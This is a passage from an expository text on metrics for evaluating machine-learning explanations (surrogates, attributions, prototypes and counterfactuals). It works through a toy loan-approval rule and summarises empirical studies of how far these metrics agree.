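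Interaction strength is the share of the variation in the output that the main effects fail to explain. For the lender, the approval rate is 3/4 with steady income and 0 without it, so the main effect of A is a difference of 3/4. For low debt, the rates are 1/2 and 1/4, a difference of 1/4, and credit history has the same effect as low debt. The best approximation without interactions therefore starts at −1/4 and adds 3/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/4 for C. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, its errors are:

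| Applicant (A,B,C) | Decision | Main effects only | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | −1/4 | 1/16 |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1,1) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1/16 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | 3/4 | 1/16 |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The squared errors add up to 1/2. Always predicting the average output, 3/8, would give a sum of 15/8. Interaction strength is the first sum divided by the second, which is 4/15, or about 0.27.

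The tree, the rules and the weighted sum make the same decisions, so they all get the same results, 3, 1 and 4/15, but only if the evaluator measures those decisions. The total 2A + B + C, before it is compared with the threshold of 3, only adds separate effects, so its interaction strength is 0. Many classifiers return a score that a threshold then turns into a decision, so evaluators have to choose whether to measure the score or the decision. The results also depend on the data. If every applicant had steady income, only two features could change a decision, and the interaction strength would rise to 1/3.

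Three numbers also don't always produce a ranking. The surrogate "approve if A and B, otherwise refuse" uses two features while the lender's rule uses three, but the surrogate's interaction strength is higher, at 1/3 compared with 4/15. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts the interactions instead of measuring their strength. All three pairs of features interact in the lender's rule and only one pair does in the surrogate, so the surrogate is simpler by this count.

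A measure that doesn't depend on a model's form can give a poor score to a model that is easy to read, as Molnar and colleagues acknowledge. In their experiment with data on abalone, a kind of shellfish, a tree with at most two levels had a higher main effect complexity (3.0) than a random forest (1.7), which combines the predictions of many trees. The two-level tree is much easier to read, but its output jumps at its splits and is therefore harder to approximate with straight lines.

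The measures also require a function that can be run on many inputs, so they work for surrogates and task models but not for a list of scores or a single counterfactual. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) states that attempts to quantify interpretability in this way focus mainly on tabular data.

Molnar and colleagues did have other explanations in mind, though, and argue that a task model with few features and weak interactions is easier to explain afterwards, because plots of average effects then describe individual cases better. Without interactions, the main effects describe the model completely. A full description of a model with interactions may need a component for every combination of features, up to 7 for three features and 2,047 for eleven. The measures used by Molnar and colleagues therefore indicate how much a short attribution would have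 to leave out.

### Sizes for scores and examples

*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) proposes separate measures for attributions and examples. The size of a set of examples is the number of examples. The size of an attribution can be the number of non-zero scores, which is 2 for the lender's scores of 1/2, 1/2 and 0. But this measure counts tiny scores the same as large ones. Averaging over missing features instead of using the all-zero baseline changes the scores to 5/12, 7/24 and −1/12, and the size rises to 3 because of a feature that hardly matters.

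Effective complexity is meant to solve this problem. The evaluator ranks the features by the absolute size of their scores, keeps the top k at their actual values and lets the others vary. The effective complexity is the smallest k for which the expected error in the prediction stays below a chosen tolerance. For applicant (1,1,0), steady income and low debt together guarantee approval whatever the credit history, so the error is 0 at k = 2. With steady income alone, a quarter of the possible applicants would be refused, so the error is 1/4. With low debt alone, the error is 1/2. At a tolerance of 0.1, the effective complexity is 2 for both versions of the scores. At a tolerance of 0.3, it is 1 for the second version. In the first version, steady income and low debt are tied, so it is 1 if the evaluator ranks steady income first and 2 if the evaluator ranks low debt first.

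Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried both measures on a news text about mercenaries who denied breaching Zimbabwe's security laws. Three attribution methods each gave 25 non-zero scores, but their effective complexity was 17, 13 and 6. They then kept each method's most important words and replaced the rest with random ones. The classifier still chose the same topic in 75% to 77% of cases for all three methods, so the six words did about as well as the 17.

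However, effective complexity depends on an explanation's correctness as well as its simplicity. Suppose an attribution method wrongly gave applicant (1,1,0) the scores 0, 1/2 and 1/2. The number of non-zero scores would still be 2, as in the correct explanation, but the effective complexity would be 3, a worse score, because low debt and credit history don't determine the decision without steady income.

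Counterfactuals have their own measure, the number of features they change. The counterfactual (1,0,0) changes only debt, so its size is 1. That makes it look simpler than the surrogate, with two conditions, and the attribution, with two non-zero scores. This order depends entirely on the unit:

| What the evaluator counts | Surrogate | Attribution | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions, non-zero scores or changed features | 2 | 2 | 1 |
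| All conditions, scores or feature values shown | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| As in the first row, but for all eight applicants | 2 | 7 | 9 |

In the second row, the attribution includes its zero and the counterfactual is written out as a complete applicant. In the third row, the surrogate still has two conditions because the same rule applies to every applicant, while the other two methods produce a new explanation for each one. The surrogate is wrong about (1,0,1), but the exact list of rules, which has four conditions, would still be the shortest explanation in this row.

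The total of 7 for attributions also shows why a small size can be a bad sign. All seven non-zero scores belong to the three approved applicants. The five refused applicants get only zeros, because the lender also refuses the baseline, so there is no difference in outcome to divide among the features. Their explanations are as small as possible but contain no information about why they were refused.

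Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez conclude that no single implementation of metrics can suit pixel scores, scores for larger image regions and sets of examples alike. Zhou and colleagues state the same conclusion in almost the same words, so it probably shouldn't count as independent support.

### Long inputs and images

The view of Markus and colleagues that attributions and examples are parsimonious by nature is hardest to defend for images. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so an attribution may contain that many scores. Their view requires features that people can understand, and a single pixel arguably means too little to a person to qualify. If so, parsimony depends on the choice of features and not on the family of explanation. LIME, for example, can score patches of neighbouring pixels instead, which may reduce thousands of scores to a few dozen. For this reason, Nguyen and Rodríguez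 Martínez evaluate the choice of features separately from the explanation method.

Attributions can also grow if they include interactions. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (2024) describes a method that divides the features into groups and gives each group one score. For applicant (1,1,0), it could give steady income and low debt a joint score of 1 and credit history a score of 0, which shows that the first two work together. Putting all the features into one group is always the most accurate solution, but it explains nothing. The method therefore needs a penalty on the number of interactions to keep its explanations useful, which would be unnecessary if attributions were inherently compact.

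Counting pixels can greatly exaggerate how complex an explanation is. People take in a heatmap with one bright spot at a glance, however many scores it contains. The same is true of examples. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez explained a classifier of handwritten digits with six prototypes for each of the ten digits. Each of these 60 images has hundreds of pixels, but a reader sees it as a single digit.

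Psychologists use the word "chunk" for a group of items that a person takes in as one unit. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) describes a proposed score between 0 and 1, based on the number of chunks in a model's input and output and how much those chunks interact. In principle, chunks could be a common unit for attribution, model-based and example-based explanations. But someone has to decide what counts as a chunk, and a radiologist may see one familiar pattern in a scan where a patient sees twenty grey spots.

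### Does size predict how people perform?

If size metrics are proxies for human effort, longer explanations should take people more time or lead them to make more mistakes. Slack and colleagues tested this with 1,000 people and analysed the responses of 930. Participants worked out by hand what a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network would predict for an input. They then did the same for a slightly changed input. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time.

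| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

Participants took longer as the number of operations rose, whether on the original input, the changed input or the two tasks combined. Their accuracy fell clearly only for decision trees, although the paper's abstract makes the claim without this restriction. The operation counts of the study's logistic regressions and neural networks didn't overlap, so the effect of the count is hard to separate from that of the model type. This weakens the case for operations as a common unit, which should predict performance across model types.

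Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, varied the complexity of rule sets without changing the type of explanation. They invented aliens with particular tastes in food or reactions to medicine, so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people but kept only 367, mainly because many failed the practice questions.

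New concepts slowed people down most, by around 20 seconds, while longer rule sets slowed them down by around 10 seconds. The effect of length was statistically significant in only one of the two settings (food and medicine). Repeating the same conditions in several rules had no significant effect. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, but Lage and colleagues had asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty would have shown up mainly as extra time.

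Simple size metrics can favor rules that take people longer to use. Participants were slower when the rules defined a new concept separately and then referred to it by name than when the rules spelled it out each time. For example, the lender could define "backup" as low debt or a long credit history and replace its two rules with "approve if A and backup". The rule itself would have two conditions instead of four, but applicants would need longer to use it if the finding applies to such a small case.

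Participants also generally took longer and were less accurate when they had to say whether a change to the input would affect the answer than when they had to produce an answer themselves. The same explanation can therefore be easy to use for one purpose and hard for another, although its size stays the same.

Both experiments used models that participants could run by hand. Neither tested whether two non-zero scores take as much effort to use as two conditions, and the same task would not show this. Someone given only the scores 1/2, 1/2 and 0 for applicant (1,1,0) may take a long time to predict the decision for (1,0,1) because the explanation, however short, lacks the necessary information.

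## Why are surrogates and attributions tested for faithfulness differently?

A surrogate and the task model both return a decision for every input, so an evaluator can count how often their decisions differ. An attribution returns only scores, and the task model produces no such scores to compare them with, so the evaluator has to create evidence, usually by changing the input and checking whether the task model's output changes in line with the scores.

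### Comparing decisions

The agreement rate is the share of inputs x for which a surrogate g gives the same output as the task model f. If the outputs are numbers instead of decisions, evaluators use an average error or a correlation. The surrogate "approve if A and B, otherwise refuse" scores 7/8. The surrogate "always refuse" scores 5/8, because the lender refuses five of the eight applicants, even though this surrogate contains no information about what the lender looks at. It would score 99% for a lender who refused 99% of applicants.

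An agreement rate therefore needs a baseline. One option is to calculate the share of the possible improvement over "always refuse" that the surrogate achieves, which is (7/8 − 5/8) / (1 − 5/8) = 2/3. Another is to calculate a separate rate for each decision, as Moradi and Samwald do for unbalanced data. "Approve if A and B" matches two of the three approvals, "always refuse" matches none, and both match all five refusals. Dembinsky and colleagues also recommend comparing a surrogate with a readable model trained directly on the data. If the readable model predicts as well as the black box, it may be better to use that model instead.

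The rate also doesn't show which errors a surrogate makes. "Approve if A" scores 7/8 too, but its one error is approving (1,0,0), whom the lender refuses. An applicant who relied on this rule might apply for a loan she can't get, whereas "approve if A and B" might deter an applicant the lender would approve.

The result also depends on the choice of inputs. "Approve if A and B" is always right for the four applicants with low debt, but scores 3/4 for the four with high debt, the same as "always refuse". Evaluators of local surrogates count only inputs in the neighbourhood of the one explained, and these inputs may be real or artificially generated. If a neighbourhood consists of an applicant and everyone who differs from them in one fact, the rule scores 4/4 around (1,1,0) and 3/4 around (1,0,1). Since many methods construct surrogates to maximise agreement, the evaluator should also use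 inputs that were not used to fit them.

A surrogate can agree with the task model on all the data and still follow a different rule. Suppose low debt and a long credit history (B and C) always go together, so the only applicants are (0,0,0), (0,1,1), (1,0,0) and (1,1,1). "Approve if A and B" and "approve if A and C" both match the lender's decisions on all four, but neither is the lender's rule.

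Dembinsky and colleagues therefore list a separate group of metrics that test whether a surrogate's predictions have the same basis as the task model's. This group has only three sources, far fewer than the agreement rate. Messalas and colleagues, for example, run an attribution method on both models and measure how much their most important features overlap, while Amparore and colleagues compare the two models' counterfactuals.

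Applicant (1,1,1) shows how the first version can help. With the all-zero baseline, her Shapley scores average each feature's effect over the six orders in which the three features can be added. Steady income flips the lender's decision to approval in the four orders where it doesn't come first. In the other two, the second feature flips the decision, and that feature is low debt in one order and credit history in the other. The lender's scores are therefore 2/3 for steady income and 1/6 each for low debt and credit history. For the surrogate "approve if A and B", the scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Both models approve her, but the 0 shows that the surrogate doesn't use credit history. However, this check is only as reliable as the attribution method, and attributions are harder to test than surrogates.

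### Removing features in order

The most common test for attributions is deletion. The evaluator ranks the features by score, removes them one at a time and records how the task model's output changes. If x⁽ᵗ⁾ is the input after the removal of the t features with the highest scores, the effect is:

Δₜ = f(x) − f(x⁽ᵗ⁾)

Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, average a quantity of this kind over a set of images, where f is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. If the attribution is good, f should fall a lot early on. Evaluators can also remove the least relevant features first, and f should then fall only a little.

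For applicant (1,1,1), removing a feature means setting it to its baseline value of 0. Low debt and credit history have equal scores, so their order is arbitrary.

| Features removed | Most relevant first | Decision | Least relevant first | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1,1,1) | approve | (1,1,1) | approve |
| 1 | A removed: (0,1,1) | refuse | B removed: (1,0,1) | approve |
| 2 | B also removed: (0,0,1) | refuse | C also removed: (1,0,0) | refuse |
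| 3 | C also removed: (0,0,0) | refuse | A also removed: (0,0,0) | refuse |

The average fall over the three steps is 1 if the evaluator removes the most relevant features first, and 2/3 if the evaluator removes the least relevant first. A random order gives 7/9 on average, so here too a score is hard to interpret without a baseline.

Removing low debt alone doesn't change the decision, because the long credit history is enough for approval. Someone who looked only at that step might give low debt a score of 0. The same reasoning would give credit history a 0, yet the lender refuses the applicant if she loses both. Dembinsky and colleagues mention redundant features as a general weakness of tests that remove features. If an image contains two wheels and either is enough for the label "car", removing one may leave the prediction unchanged even though the model uses both.

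Deletion also tests only the order of the scores. An attribution of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gets the same result as one of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

### Checking the size of the scores

Sensitivity-n, a property that Ancona and colleagues defined, concerns the size of the scores. An attribution satisfies it if, for every set S of n features, the scores in S add up to the change in output when the evaluator removes S:

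sum of the scores in S = f(x) − f(x without S)

Markus and colleagues treat this as another name for the attribution literature's "completeness", but the two are the same only when n is the total number of features. The last row of the following table shows that case for (1,1,1). The table also includes scores from feature ablation, an attribution method that removes each feature separately and scores it by the change in output. Ablation gives this applicant's features scores of 1, 0 and 0.

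| Features removed | Fall in output | Sum of Shapley scores | Sum of ablation scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| A, B | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| B, C | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Shapley scores match the fall in output in one of the seven rows, while the ablation scores match it in six. But the Shapley scores have a lower total squared error, 2/3 compared with 1. The ablation scores have a single large error, because low debt and credit history both score zero even though the applicant needs one of them.

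No list of three scores could match every row. The first three rows require scores of 1, 0 and 0, but those scores don't match the row for B and C together. The mismatch occurs because the features interact in the lender's rule, so it isn't evidence of a mistake in the attribution.

Evaluators often relax the requirement and calculate the correlation between the sums and the changes in output. For single features, the Shapley scores then correlate perfectly with the falls in output, although no score equals its corresponding fall. For pairs, every fall is 1, so the correlation is undefined.

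Non-sensitivity, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez proposed, concerns the features with a score of zero. The evaluator makes two lists:

- A₀ contains the features to which the attribution gives a score of 0.
- X₀ contains the features that cannot change this prediction when they vary alone and all others keep their values.

Non-sensitivity is the number of features on exactly one of the two lists, |A₀ △ X₀|, so the best result is 0. For applicant (1,1,0), only credit history has a score of 0, and it is also the only feature that can't change the decision alone, so non-sensitivity is 0. For (1,1,1), neither low debt nor credit history can change the decision alone, but both have a score of 1/6, so non-sensitivity is 2. The ablation scores have a non-sensitivity of 0 for this applicant.

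Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez describe X₀ as the features on which the model does not functionally depend. By that description, X₀ should be empty, because the lender uses all three features. That would reverse the ranking, giving the Shapley scores 0 and ablation 2. The results differ because a feature matters under their formula only if changing it alone affects this applicant's result, whereas their description covers any feature the model uses.

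They also propose monotonicity, the rank correlation between the absolute scores and the expected error from not knowing each feature. Both attributions get a perfect 1 for (1,1,1) because both rank steady income first and tie the other two features. Even for a model with three yes-or-no inputs, the Shapley scores can do better than, worse than or as well as ablation, depending on the metric.

### Unrealistic inputs and retraining

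All these tests need a way to remove a feature. The lender can evaluate an applicant with every fact set to 0, but an image classifier's training data probably contains no photographs with hundreds of grey squares in them. The classifier's output may therefore fall even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) used a deletion test on VGG-16, an image classifier, to compare random scores with those of Grad-CAM, an attribution method that highlights regions of an image. The classifier's performance fell faster when they removed pixels in random order than in Grad-CAM's order, so by the test's criterion the random scores are the better explanation. This is probably because scattered gaps damage the whole image, while Grad-CAM's highest scores cluster in one region, and removing those pixels leaves the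 rest intact.

Hooker and colleagues designed the remove-and-retrain test, described earlier, to solve this problem. The evaluator deletes the t highest-scoring features of each input from the test data as well as the training data, and the result is:

fall in accuracy = accuracy of f on the original data − accuracy of fₜ on the reduced data

Here fₜ is the retrained model. Its training data included gaps, so inputs with gaps are no longer outside its training distribution. A larger fall is supposed to mean a better attribution. The test requires training a new model for every attribution method and every value of t, which Duan and colleagues consider too much computation for large comparisons.

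A second lender illustrates Zhou and colleagues' objection that the retrained model may reveal little about the original. This lender approves applicants if A and B hold and never looks at credit history. Suppose again that low debt and a long credit history always go together, and that the four possible applicants are equally common. If the evaluator sets low debt to 0 for everyone, this lender refuses them all, and its accuracy falls from 4/4 to 3/4. A retrained model can use credit history instead and still get all four right. Its accuracy reflects the fact that low debt is replaceable in the data, not how the original lender decides, so the test wouldn't reward an attribution that correctly gave low debt a high score.

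The pattern of missing values can itself reveal the label. Every feature of the first lender's refused applicants scores zero, so an evaluator might remove the top feature of each approved applicant and nothing from the others. A new model that can recognise a missing value could then learn to approve anyone who has one. It would be perfectly accurate even though the evaluator had removed the most important feature from every approved applicant.

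Rong and colleagues got contradictory rankings from removing the most and the least relevant features, and they blamed leaked information. They proposed replacing the removed pixels with noisy estimates based on the remaining ones, without retraining the model. Duan and colleagues tried this on a wider range of models and datasets, and the rankings were no more consistent than those from simple baselines.

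### How much do the metrics disagree?

The disagreements in the lending example also occur with real data. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, feature ablation and Kernel SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) on 32 datasets. They trained three types of model on each dataset and measured faithfulness in two ways. Faithfulness Estimate, which ranges from −1 to 1, is high if removing features with higher scores changes the prediction more. Selectivity is based on deleting features in order of importance, and lower values are better.

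They grouped the results by the models' F1 score, a measure of predictive performance. These are the averages for the largest group, with F1 scores between 70% and 75%, on inputs that all three models classified correctly:

| Attribution method | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.196 | 0.495 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.450 | 0.500 |
| Feature ablation | 0.905 | 0.488 |

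Ablation scores far higher than the other methods on the first metric, Faithfulness Estimate, and LIME scores far lower. On the second, the methods hardly differ, and LIME is marginally better than Kernel SHAP. Pereira and colleagues suspect that ablation does so well on Faithfulness Estimate because the method and the metric use the same kind of perturbation. This happens in the first three rows of the table for (1,1,1), where ablation matches the fall in output by construction. LIME's low score may partly reflect its settings, since Pereira and colleagues used a narrow neighbourhood and only 200 samples per explanation.

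In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on house price and wine quality data. They trained 85 models for each dataset and kept those with an error within 15% of the best, which left 16 for houses and 27 for wine. They checked whether changing the feature with the highest score moves the prediction more than changing the one with the lowest. They also checked whether the top two features move the prediction in proportion to their scores.

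| Share of cases that fail | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score against lowest | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Proportion between the top two | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The first check is easy to pass because it compares only the two extremes. The second is hard to pass, and Shapley values weren't designed to pass it. For applicant (1,1,1), steady income has four times the score of low debt, but removing steady income alone changes the output by 1, while removing low debt alone doesn't change it. Spieker and colleagues accept that an explanation can fail a check without being faulty. Still, a reader who takes a score of 0.4 to mean twice the effect of 0.2 will often be wrong about these models.

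They also found that 26% to 33% of the features with scores near zero could shift the prediction or the explanation by more than the chosen tolerance. The scores were still informative, since their average rank correlation with the effects was between 0.29 and 0.71, compared with about 0 for random scores.

Larger studies of image classifiers had already found similar problems. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 explanation methods on 20 metrics of faithfulness, robustness and complexity, making 7,560 combinations across different models and types of data. For each method, they tested whether metrics of the same quality, such as faithfulness, ranked it more consistently than random rankings would. On image data, the metrics usually agreed about Kernel SHAP and two other methods. For four methods, including DeepLIFT and a version of deletion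 called occlusion, the metrics agreed significantly more than chance in only about 27% of cases.

The other 73% may still include cases of moderate agreement, which a test on a handful of rankings can easily miss. But the 27% is an average that includes the complexity metrics, which almost always agreed with each other, so the figure for faithfulness alone may well be lower.

Duan and colleagues found that even a single type of test can give conflicting results. They ran deletion tests on eight attribution methods with six model architectures and four image datasets. The rankings of the methods differed greatly depending on the architecture, the dataset, and whether they removed the most or the least relevant pixels first. But the rankings stayed very similar when they tested the same model at different points in its training, so noise alone can't explain the differences. A ranking from one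 architecture and one dataset is therefore weak evidence about which attribution method is more faithful in general.

### Are scores a linear model?

One objection to testing the two families separately is that additive attributions, such as Shapley values, can be written as a small linear model. LIME and Kernel SHAP obtain their scores by fitting such a model. An evaluator could run the linear model and calculate its agreement rate, as in the earlier example with applicant (1,1,0).

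For applicant (1,1,1), the linear model is:

g(A,B,C) = 2/3 × A + 1/6 × B + 1/6 × C

The function g returns a number, so the evaluator needs a threshold to turn it into a decision. If g approves applicants with a total of at least 1/2, it wrongly approves (1,0,0) and matches the lender on seven of the eight applicants. With a threshold of 3/4, it matches on all eight. With a threshold of 1, it approves only (1,1,1) and matches on six. The attribution is the same in all three cases, and its scores alone give no reason to choose one threshold over another.

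An evaluator can avoid the threshold by measuring the error of the totals directly, but this may favour different scores. The squared errors of g over the eight applicants add up to 2/3, while those of the best approximation without interactions, from the discussion of simplicity, add up to 1/2. The weights of that approximation are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4, but the difference in output between this applicant and the baseline is 1. An evaluator who judged attributions only by their fit would therefore prefer scores that break the rule on which Shapley values are based, that the scores add up to this difference.

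The range of inputs is another difficulty. The scores for applicant (1,1,0) come from comparing her with the all-zero baseline, and she has no credit history to remove, so they concern only four of the eight applicants: (0,0,0), (0,1,0), (1,0,0) and (1,1,0). Even within the correct range, a high agreement rate may be uninformative. The refused applicant (0,1,1) has a score of 0 for every feature, so the corresponding linear model always returns 0. This matches the lender's decision on all four applicants in the model's range, so its agreement rate is 100% even though it explains nothing.

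An experiment by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez shows that a surrogate that fits better can give a worse explanation. They trained a decision tree to identify which of twelve copyists had written a passage of a medieval Bible, and used LIME to explain one prediction. They could read from the tree which features it used and in which direction. With the original features, LIME ranked the right ones highest, but its linear model reproduced only 13% of the variation in the tree's output. When they replaced three randomly chosen features with a meaningless value, the figure rose to 39%, but the explanation was wrong, especially about which features counted for or against the copyist.

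Some attributions also aren't meant to divide up the output. Wang and Wang give the example of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each feature. For the weighted sum 2A + B + C from the previous section and applicant (1,1,0), the contributions to her total of 3 are 2, 1 and 0, while the gradient is 2, 1 and 1. Credit history contributes nothing because she doesn't have one, but having one would add 1 to her total. The contributions would therefore do better on a deletion test and the gradient would do better on a test that adds features, although both are correct.

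The objection holds for methods that fit a linear model. Their fit is worth reporting because it measures how well the linear model approximates the task model in the chosen neighbourhood. But it can't replace the tests for attributions, because readers usually see the attribution scores without the threshold, the range or the rest of the linear model.

### Tests with a known answer

If researchers know how the task model works, they can compare the scores with the features it uses. To make this possible, they can build a model that people can read, or create artificial data in which only certain features determine the label. Many instead use human annotations, such as a box drawn around the object in a photograph, but like the credit experts' list, these may not match what the model uses.

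Wang and Wang demonstrated this weakness with a linear model that classified handwritten digits, for which each pixel's contribution is known exactly. These contributions scored 100% on the Pointing Game, which measures how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the annotated box. They then changed the model so that the top-left pixel made the largest contribution to every digit. This raised the totals for all ten digits equally, so the model's decisions and its accuracy of 79.51% stayed the same. The Pointing Game score fell to 0%, although the explanation was still exactly right.

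They also made tiny changes to photographs, invisible to people, that let an untrained, randomly initialised VGG-16 classify 99.96% of them correctly. Grad-CAM's explanations picked out the objects less neatly for this network than for a trained one, but there is no reason to expect a network that has learned nothing about the objects to rely on them. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that an uninformative method can also score well against annotations. For example, a method that always highlights the centre of an image can do so because photographers tend to put objects there.

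A readable model avoids this problem, but it doesn't always provide one correct list of scores. The lender's rule is completely known, yet the lists 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1, 0, 0 are both correct for (1,1,1), each under its own definition. The evaluator can still test for properties that any reasonable definition would require, and an attribution that lacks one of them is wrong whichever definition it uses. Steady income should get the highest score, and low debt and credit history should get equal scores. If the application form also asked for the applicant's favourite colour, which the lender ignores, that feature should get a score of 0.

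A known rule is less useful for testing surrogates, because differently worded surrogates can be equally correct. The evaluator can still require a surrogate to make the same decisions as the rule, but the task model already provides those decisions for any input, including inputs that don't appear in the data. If low debt and a long credit history always go together, the error in "approve if A and B" never shows up among real applicants. The evaluator can find it without knowing the lender's rule, by submitting an invented application with the values (1,0,1).

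## How are example-based explanations tested?

In 2020, Markus and colleagues knew of no metrics for example-based explanations, partly because the methods have different aims. Four years later, a review by Bayrak and Bach listed 66 metrics for counterfactuals, according to an overview by Dembinsky and colleagues. Because the methods still differ in their aims, evaluators need separate tests for prototypes, counterfactuals and influential training examples.

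### Prototypes

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez propose two metrics for a set of N examples that explains a prediction y*:

non-representativeness = sum of l(y*, f(x)) over all examples x, divided by N

diversity = sum of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of different examples, divided by 2N

Here f is the task model, l is a loss that penalises predictions other than y*, and d is a distance between inputs. With the simplest loss, which is 0 when f predicts y* and 1 otherwise, non-representativeness is the share of examples for which f does not predict y*. Non-representativeness should be low and diversity should be high.

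Suppose the lender explains its approvals with (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). It approves both, so non-representativeness is 0. They differ in two facts, and the sum counts this distance once in each direction, so diversity is 4/4 = 1. Adding (1,1,1) raises diversity to 8/6 = 4/3, even though the new example lies between the other two and the average distance between examples falls from 2 to 4/3. Diversity equals the average distance multiplied by (N − 1)/2, which increases with the number of examples N, so scores are comparable only for sets of the same size.

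In their experiment with handwritten digits, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez avoided this problem by having each method select six prototypes per digit:

| Method | Non-representativeness (lower is better) | Diversity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| K-medoids | 0.04 | 8.81 |
| MMD-critic | 0.30 | 9.59 |
| ProtoDash | 0.70 | 11.01 |

The two metrics rank the methods in opposite orders. K-medoids selected the most representative prototypes, but its examples might lead a reader to conclude that a 4 always has an open top, whereas MMD-critic's examples included a 4 with a closed top. Even prototypes that score poorly on non-representativeness can be useful, since ProtoDash's prototypes suggested that the network may mistake a 4 for a 5 and a 7 for a 2.

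Non-representativeness also depends only on the predictions for the prototypes. If only one approved applicant in a thousand lacked a long credit history, (1,1,0) would still get a perfect 0 as a prototype of approval, even though it would be very atypical.

Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *From Confusion to Clarity*, try to measure typicality too. Their framework, ProtoScore, is for neural networks that classify an input by comparing it with learned prototypes. Such a network first converts each input into a shorter list of numbers, its position in a "latent space". ProtoScore groups the data into clusters in this space, calculates nine scores and averages them with equal weights. Seven of the scores are based on properties listed by Nauta and colleagues, and Monke and colleagues added the other two, input completeness and cohesion of latent space.

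ProtoScore was tried on two methods, MAP and MSP, with ECG200, a dataset of heart recordings. Five models were trained with each method, each with four prototypes. The last two columns give the averages over the five models.

| Property | What ProtoScore measures | MAP | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of inputs with the same prediction as their prototype | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Consistency | How close prototypes from repeated training runs are | 0.39 | 0.51 |
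| Continuity | How close an input's prototype stays after adding noise to the input | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Contrastivity | Distance between the prototypes | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Covariate complexity | Whether prototypes lie near their own cluster and far from others | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Compactness | Number of prototypes (fewer is better) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Confidence | How close inputs are to their prototypes | 0.65 | 0.54 |
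| Input completeness | Share of clusters with a prototype near the centre | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Cohesion of latent space | How well the clusters separate | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Total | Average of the nine | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Monke and colleagues conclude that MAP produces better prototypes overall. But its lead comes entirely from input completeness, and without that property both methods average 0.66. A prototype counts towards input completeness only if it is closer to the centre of a cluster than the cluster's members are on average. In four of the five MSP models, no prototype met this threshold. A looser threshold might have produced a tie, so the individual scores are more informative than the total. Monke and colleagues advise users to look at both.

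Correctness is the rate at which the model agrees with a surrogate that gives every input the prediction of its prototype. Suppose the lender's prototypes are (1,1,1) for approval and (0,0,0) for refusal, and each applicant belongs to the prototype with which they share more facts. The only mismatch is (0,1,1), who is closer to the approval prototype but is refused, so correctness is 7/8. For an attribution, the evaluator had to invent a rule that turned scores into decisions. A prototype network needs no such rule because it already compares inputs with prototypes to make its predictions, so the agreement rate is still meaningful. If another method selects prototypes to explain a black box, the evaluator has to choose how to measure similarity, and the result depends on that choice.

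The other scores are harder to use elsewhere. The lender has no latent space, so ProtoScore can't evaluate its prototypes. For networks that have one, four of the nine scores depend on its scale. Confidence, for example, is e raised to the negative of the average distance between inputs and their prototypes, so an average distance of 0.4 gives a score of 0.67. Doubling every coordinate in the latent space and adjusting the classifier to match would leave all predictions the same but lower the score to 0.45. Comparing two networks on this score makes sense only if their latent spaces have a common scale.

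### Counterfactuals

Evaluators usually check a counterfactual z for an input x against some or all of these properties:

- **Validity:** the task model gives z the desired prediction.
- **Proximity:** z is close to x.
- **Sparsity:** z differs from x in few features. Many papers report the number or share of changed features as "sparsity", so a lower value is better.
- **Plausibility:** z resembles real data, for instance because it lies in a region with many data points.
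- **Actionability:** z changes only what a person can change, and only in a possible direction. It shouldn't require anyone to become younger.

These properties can conflict. Take the refused applicant (1,0,0), who has steady income but high debt and a short credit history. Suppose again that low debt and a long credit history always go together in the lender's data.

| Counterfactual | Decision | Facts changed | Found in the data |
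|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0) | approve | 1 | no |
| (1,0,1) | approve | 1 | no |
| (1,1,1) | approve | 2 | yes |

All three are valid. The first two are closer and sparser, but only the third is plausible. The first may still be the best advice, because the applicant could pay off her debt but can't acquire a long credit history by next month. A plausibility metric would score this advice poorly because nobody in the data has low debt without a long credit history.

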